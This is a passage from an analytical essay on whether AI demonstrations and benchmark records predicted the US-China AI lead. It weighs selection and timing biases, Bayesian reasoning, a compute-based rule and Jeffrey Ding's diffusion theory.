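| Falcon-40B, 2023 | The UAE has technology leadership | no | no | yes, for other reasons | no | *did not track* |
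| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | China has caught up | no | yes | partly | partly | *did not track* |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | America's lead is gone | no | yes | partly | no | *did not track* so far |
| Olympiad scores, 2026 | Chinese companies are in the front rank at contest mathematics | no | yes | – | partly | *tracked* so far |

These entries are judgements, and a strict reader could turn several of the "partly" entries into "no".

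The demonstrations tracked talent best. A team that sets a record has to be good, even if its system turns out not to be the best. One team is a tiny sample of a country's talent, but the Chinese results in the table came from about a dozen organisations, which is better evidence. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American frontier labs with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones.

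The demonstrations were least informative about computing power. Only AlphaGo and ChatGPT gave the right impression, and an American company supplied the computing power for both. None of the other nine gave any sign of how far the country that produced it trailed in chips, and R1 led many investors to believe that chips mattered less than they did.

Demonstrations of frontier models predicted the leader almost as badly, although most of the headlines since 2021 were about them. A comparison of inputs did better. In May 2025, four months after R1, the security company Recorded Future (2025) compared the two countries on funding, regulation, talent, diffusion, models and compute. It found that China trailed or had no clear lead on each, and expected it to remain a close second. It estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind, somewhat less than the gap at the end of that year.

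### Features that might explain the difference

The next table shows tests of five features that should make a claim more trustworthy. A case fits a feature if it had the feature and its claim held up at least partly, or if it lacked the feature and its claim failed.

| Feature | Cases that fit | Cases that do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could use the system | ChatGPT, reading test, Wu Dao 2.0, Ernie Bot | AlphaGo, ImageNet, face recognition, Olympiad, Falcon, R1, Kimi K3 |
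| The test was held out | AlphaGo, ImageNet, face recognition, ChatGPT, Olympiad, Wu Dao 2.0, Ernie Bot, Falcon, R1 | reading test, Kimi K3 |
| Someone other than the developer chose the task | ImageNet, face recognition, ChatGPT, Olympiad, Wu Dao 2.0, Ernie Bot, R1 | AlphaGo, reading test, Falcon, Kimi K3 |
| Rivals did not match the result within months | AlphaGo, face recognition, ChatGPT, reading test, Wu Dao 2.0, Ernie Bot, Falcon, R1, Kimi K3 | ImageNet, Olympiad |
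| The system needed scarce compute | AlphaGo, ChatGPT, reading test, Falcon, R1 | ImageNet, face recognition, Kimi K3 |

Public access made mistakes in the first headlines easier to correct, though it did not make those headlines more accurate. Researchers found the fault in Falcon's ranking within weeks and measured Kimi K3 within days, but nobody has properly measured the largest Wu Dao model.

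Whether a demonstration had a held-out test fit the verdicts much better, in nine cases out of 11. That count is generous because it treats AlphaGo's live opponents and the questions ChatGPT's users made up as held-out tests. Counting those two as having no held-out test would reduce the fit to seven cases. A feature unrelated to the verdicts, with a one-half chance of fitting each case, would fit nine or more about 3% of the time and seven or more 27% of the time.

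Comparing one model's results on different tests is better evidence, because the model stays the same. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen and about eight months behind on CAISI's own suite. The measured gap between countries can also change quickly with the test. On 9 October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* reported a gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. Eighteen days later, the new, mostly private edition of Artificial Analysis' index put the best open-weight model 12 points behind, though on a different scale and with harder tests.

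Who chose the task mattered less. DeepMind itself chose Go for AlphaGo, and the claim that China was behind was still right. The claims based on Falcon's and Alibaba's strong test results failed, even though independent organisations had chosen the tests. A neutral organiser also cannot make everyone enter, and no American company took part in the 2017 ImageNet contest.

How quickly rivals matched a result is a good guide to whether a claimed lead was real. Microsoft matched Alibaba's reading score in the same month, and OpenAI's o1 was already out when R1 appeared, but no Chinese developer matched ChatGPT for over a year. The two exceptions, ImageNet and the Olympiad, involved claims to be among the leaders, which can be true of several teams at once. An observer on launch day usually can't know how long rivals will take, so this test is mainly a reason to wait a few months before drawing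 conclusions.

The evidence on scarce compute is thin, because Ernie Bot, the Olympiad systems and Wu Dao 2.0 have no published compute figures. Falcon-40B was trained with an estimated 2.4 × 10²³ operations, about a ninetieth of GPT-4's total, and scored 101.7 on Epoch AI's index, against 125.8 for GPT-4. Comparing the two training runs in May 2023 would have cast doubt on whether Falcon-40B was a frontier model. But a large training run doesn't guarantee a lead. Falcon-180B and Kimi K3 both took a great deal of computing power to train, and neither put its country in front.

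Whether a claim held up depended at least as much on its wording as on any of these features. The ImageNet and Olympiad claims held up because they were modest. A claim that China led in AI would have failed in both cases.

### Flattering tests and flattering dates

Two biases affect nearly all the demonstrations. Companies publish the results that make them look good, and the press tends to compare countries when a challenger looks strongest.

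Selection can raise a score even when nobody cheats. Suppose, for illustration, a company enters ten equally good versions of a model in a ranking by users' votes. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of ten points, the best of the ten will score about 15 points above its true level on average. A company that publishes only that version will look better than a rival of the same quality that entered one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an analysis of the voting site Arena by Singh and colleagues, simulated this kind of strategy and found that it skews the ratings. It also found that Arena gave open-weight models much less data than closed ones, in some cases less than half as much. Because the leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, this could put them at a disadvantage, while selection helps whoever tests the most versions.

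Companies can also make their country look weaker by holding models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. scaling01 noted that Anthropic's staff had access to the model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement, though possibly in a different version.

The timing bias arises because a country's lag is smallest on the day it sets a new national record and grows until the next one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country sets a record every four months and is five months behind on each release day. Its lag grows to nine months just before the next release and averages seven, but a headline on release day would report five. Epoch AI's data have the same pattern, with a minimum lag of four months and a mean of seven.

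A lead measured in points jumps whenever the leader releases a model, so it looks small just before a release. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's next model followed within three weeks.

The usual lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. scaling01 also estimated a forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. K3's usual lag was about five months, but its forward-looking lag behind Mythos Preview was projected to be 11 months, with a range of roughly nine to 14. Both can be right, but the forward-looking lag depends on a forecast.

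The difference appears in open-weight models too. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best of them trailed closed models by four months on average, and by eight points on its index. The frontier usually advances 14 points a year, so eight points is almost seven months of progress.

### How far one result should move a belief

A demonstration is strong evidence of a lead only if it would be much less likely without one. Bayes' rule puts this into numbers:

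odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the country leads ÷ chance of the result if it does not)

All the numbers in this example are invented. A country starts with a 20% chance of leading, which is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. A result that is 1.5 times as likely if the country leads as if it doesn't raises the odds to 0.375 and the probability to 0.375 / 1.375, or 27%. A result that is five times as likely raises the odds to 1.25 and the probability to 56%, which is still close to even.

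A record is weaker evidence that a country leads in AI when the developer chooses which results to publish. Suppose a leading country's model would set a record on any given benchmark 60% of the time and a follower's 30% of the time. If the benchmark was chosen in advance, a record would raise the probability that the country leads from, say, 20% to 33%. But if the developer tries ten independent benchmarks and publishes its best result, the chance of at least one record is almost 100% for the leader and 97% for the follower, so a record would raise the probability from 20% to only 20.5%.

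The most informative tests are therefore those that a follower would probably fail. For example, UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on writing software attacks, where the most serious step was taking control of the target program. K3 did this in none of 41 tasks, while the strongest American models averaged 20. Success at that step by a Chinese model would have been much better evidence of parity than first place in building web pages.

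A new result should also count for less when it resembles earlier ones. Records on similar public benchmarks partly repeat the same evidence, so multiplying their likelihood ratios together would overstate the evidence that a country leads.

### A simple rule based on compute

A simple alternative to relying on demonstrations is to predict that the country with the most compute this year will have the best models next year. The United States has led China in compute every year since 2022, so this rule predicts that the United States would have the best models in each year from 2023 to 2026. The prediction has been correct for all four years, though 2026 has a few weeks left.

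Demonstrations did much worse on the same question. Wu Dao 2.0, ChatGPT, Ernie Bot, Falcon-40B and R1 all led to claims about language models and are at least a year old. Of these, only ChatGPT pointed to the country with the best models a year later.

The comparison is biased against demonstrations, because these cases include many surprising challengers and few routine American launches. Counting every American record as a showcase would have added dozens of easy correct predictions. The rule's four successes are also weak evidence, because a rule with a 70% chance of being right each year would get four in a row about a quarter of the time. The years aren't independent either, since a country with a large lead usually keeps it for another year. "The United States will lead" and "last year's leader will lead again" would also have been right every time. Only a year in which one country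 had the most compute and another had the best models could distinguish these rules, and there hasn't been one.

The best reason to trust the compute rule is that a country with more chips can run more experiments and larger training runs. The link between compute and performance is looser for single companies. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, GPT-5 took about an eighth as much compute to train as xAI's Grok 4, yet it scored higher. Compute probably helps a country most when several capable laboratories have plenty of it.

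The rule also has to specify whose compute counts. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), senior fellow Chris McGuire cited a White House statement that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If this is true, counting only the chips in China would miss some of the compute Chinese companies use. McGuire concluded that China was becoming more reliant on American technology while staying six to eight months behind. This conclusion supports his own policy position, since he wanted to cut off China's access to that technology.

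The compute rule may soon be tested. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls and measures against distillation tighten. If Chinese companies lose access to chips in 2027 and the lag doesn't grow, the rule will look weaker.

### Jeffrey Ding's case for diffusion

Demonstrations and the compute rule both concern who builds the best models. Jeffrey Ding, who wrote the 2018 index and now teaches at George Washington University, thinks this is the wrong thing to compare in the long run. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* examines why some states rose during past industrial revolutions. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that the usual explanation centres on innovation, with the country that dominates the new leading industries pulling ahead.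 His cases, from the first Industrial Revolution to the US-Japan rivalry in information technology, pointed to a different explanation.

Ding argues that the biggest gains come from *general purpose technologies*, such as electricity, which are useful across the economy. They raise productivity only after many ordinary firms adopt them, which takes decades. Countries benefit more from having schools, companies and institutions that spread the necessary skills than from inventing the technology first, according to the Elliott School's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

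A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that AI raises an adopter's output by 10% in a country with the best models and by 8% in one with slightly older models. These gains are invented, but take the actual adoption rates of 28.3% for the United States and 61% for Singapore. The economy-wide gains are

0.283 × 10% ≈ 2.8% and 0.61 × 8% ≈ 4.9%.

The country with the weaker models gains more. The share of users is a rough guide to productivity, since it counts occasional use the same as rebuilding a business around AI, but the gap in model quality would have to be much wider to reverse the result.

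Ding (2023), in *Testimony before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, applied the theory to China. He distinguished a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity to spread innovations, and said that, judged by the second, China was "far from being a science and technology superpower". CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025) summarises his view that Beijing puts innovation first. If so, China's race to match American models partly distracts it from its larger weakness in spreading innovations.

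R1 illustrates the difference between attention and useful adoption. Its downloads soared and it shook the stock market, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They thought GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. Their claim about R1 is sweeping, but if it is even roughly right, GLM-5.3 did more for China's position than R1, despite being less famous.

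The strongest objection is that AI may differ from steam or electricity because it can help to improve itself. scaling01 makes a version of this argument. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need, has been doubling about every four months. Starting from eight hours, that length would reach about 500 hours after two more years and about 4,000 hours, or two working years, after three. A country that got there first could put the equivalent of huge numbers of skilled programmers to work, including on the next generation of AI. Its lead would then grow while its rival was still spreading older models through its factories. The leader could also keep its best models at home, leaving other countries with nothing comparable to adopt.

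Ding's historical cases cannot rule this out, since no earlier technology did much of its own research. When ChinaTalk pressed him on the difference between a two-year and a 20-year horizon, he answered that productivity growth sustains a country's economy in the long run. That is a good defence of the theory over 20 years, but it doesn't address the objection that two years might settle the matter.

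The evidence so far is mixed. On Epoch AI's index the American lead shrank between the end of 2023 and August 2026, although American laboratories were by then using AI heavily in their own work, which should have widened a self-reinforcing lead. On the Artificial Analysis index the lead grew in late 2026, but a cluster of American releases could explain that. If it is still growing in late 2027, after several more Chinese releases, the objection will be much stronger. Otherwise Ding's question of how many firms use the technology well will remain the better guide to who gains from it.
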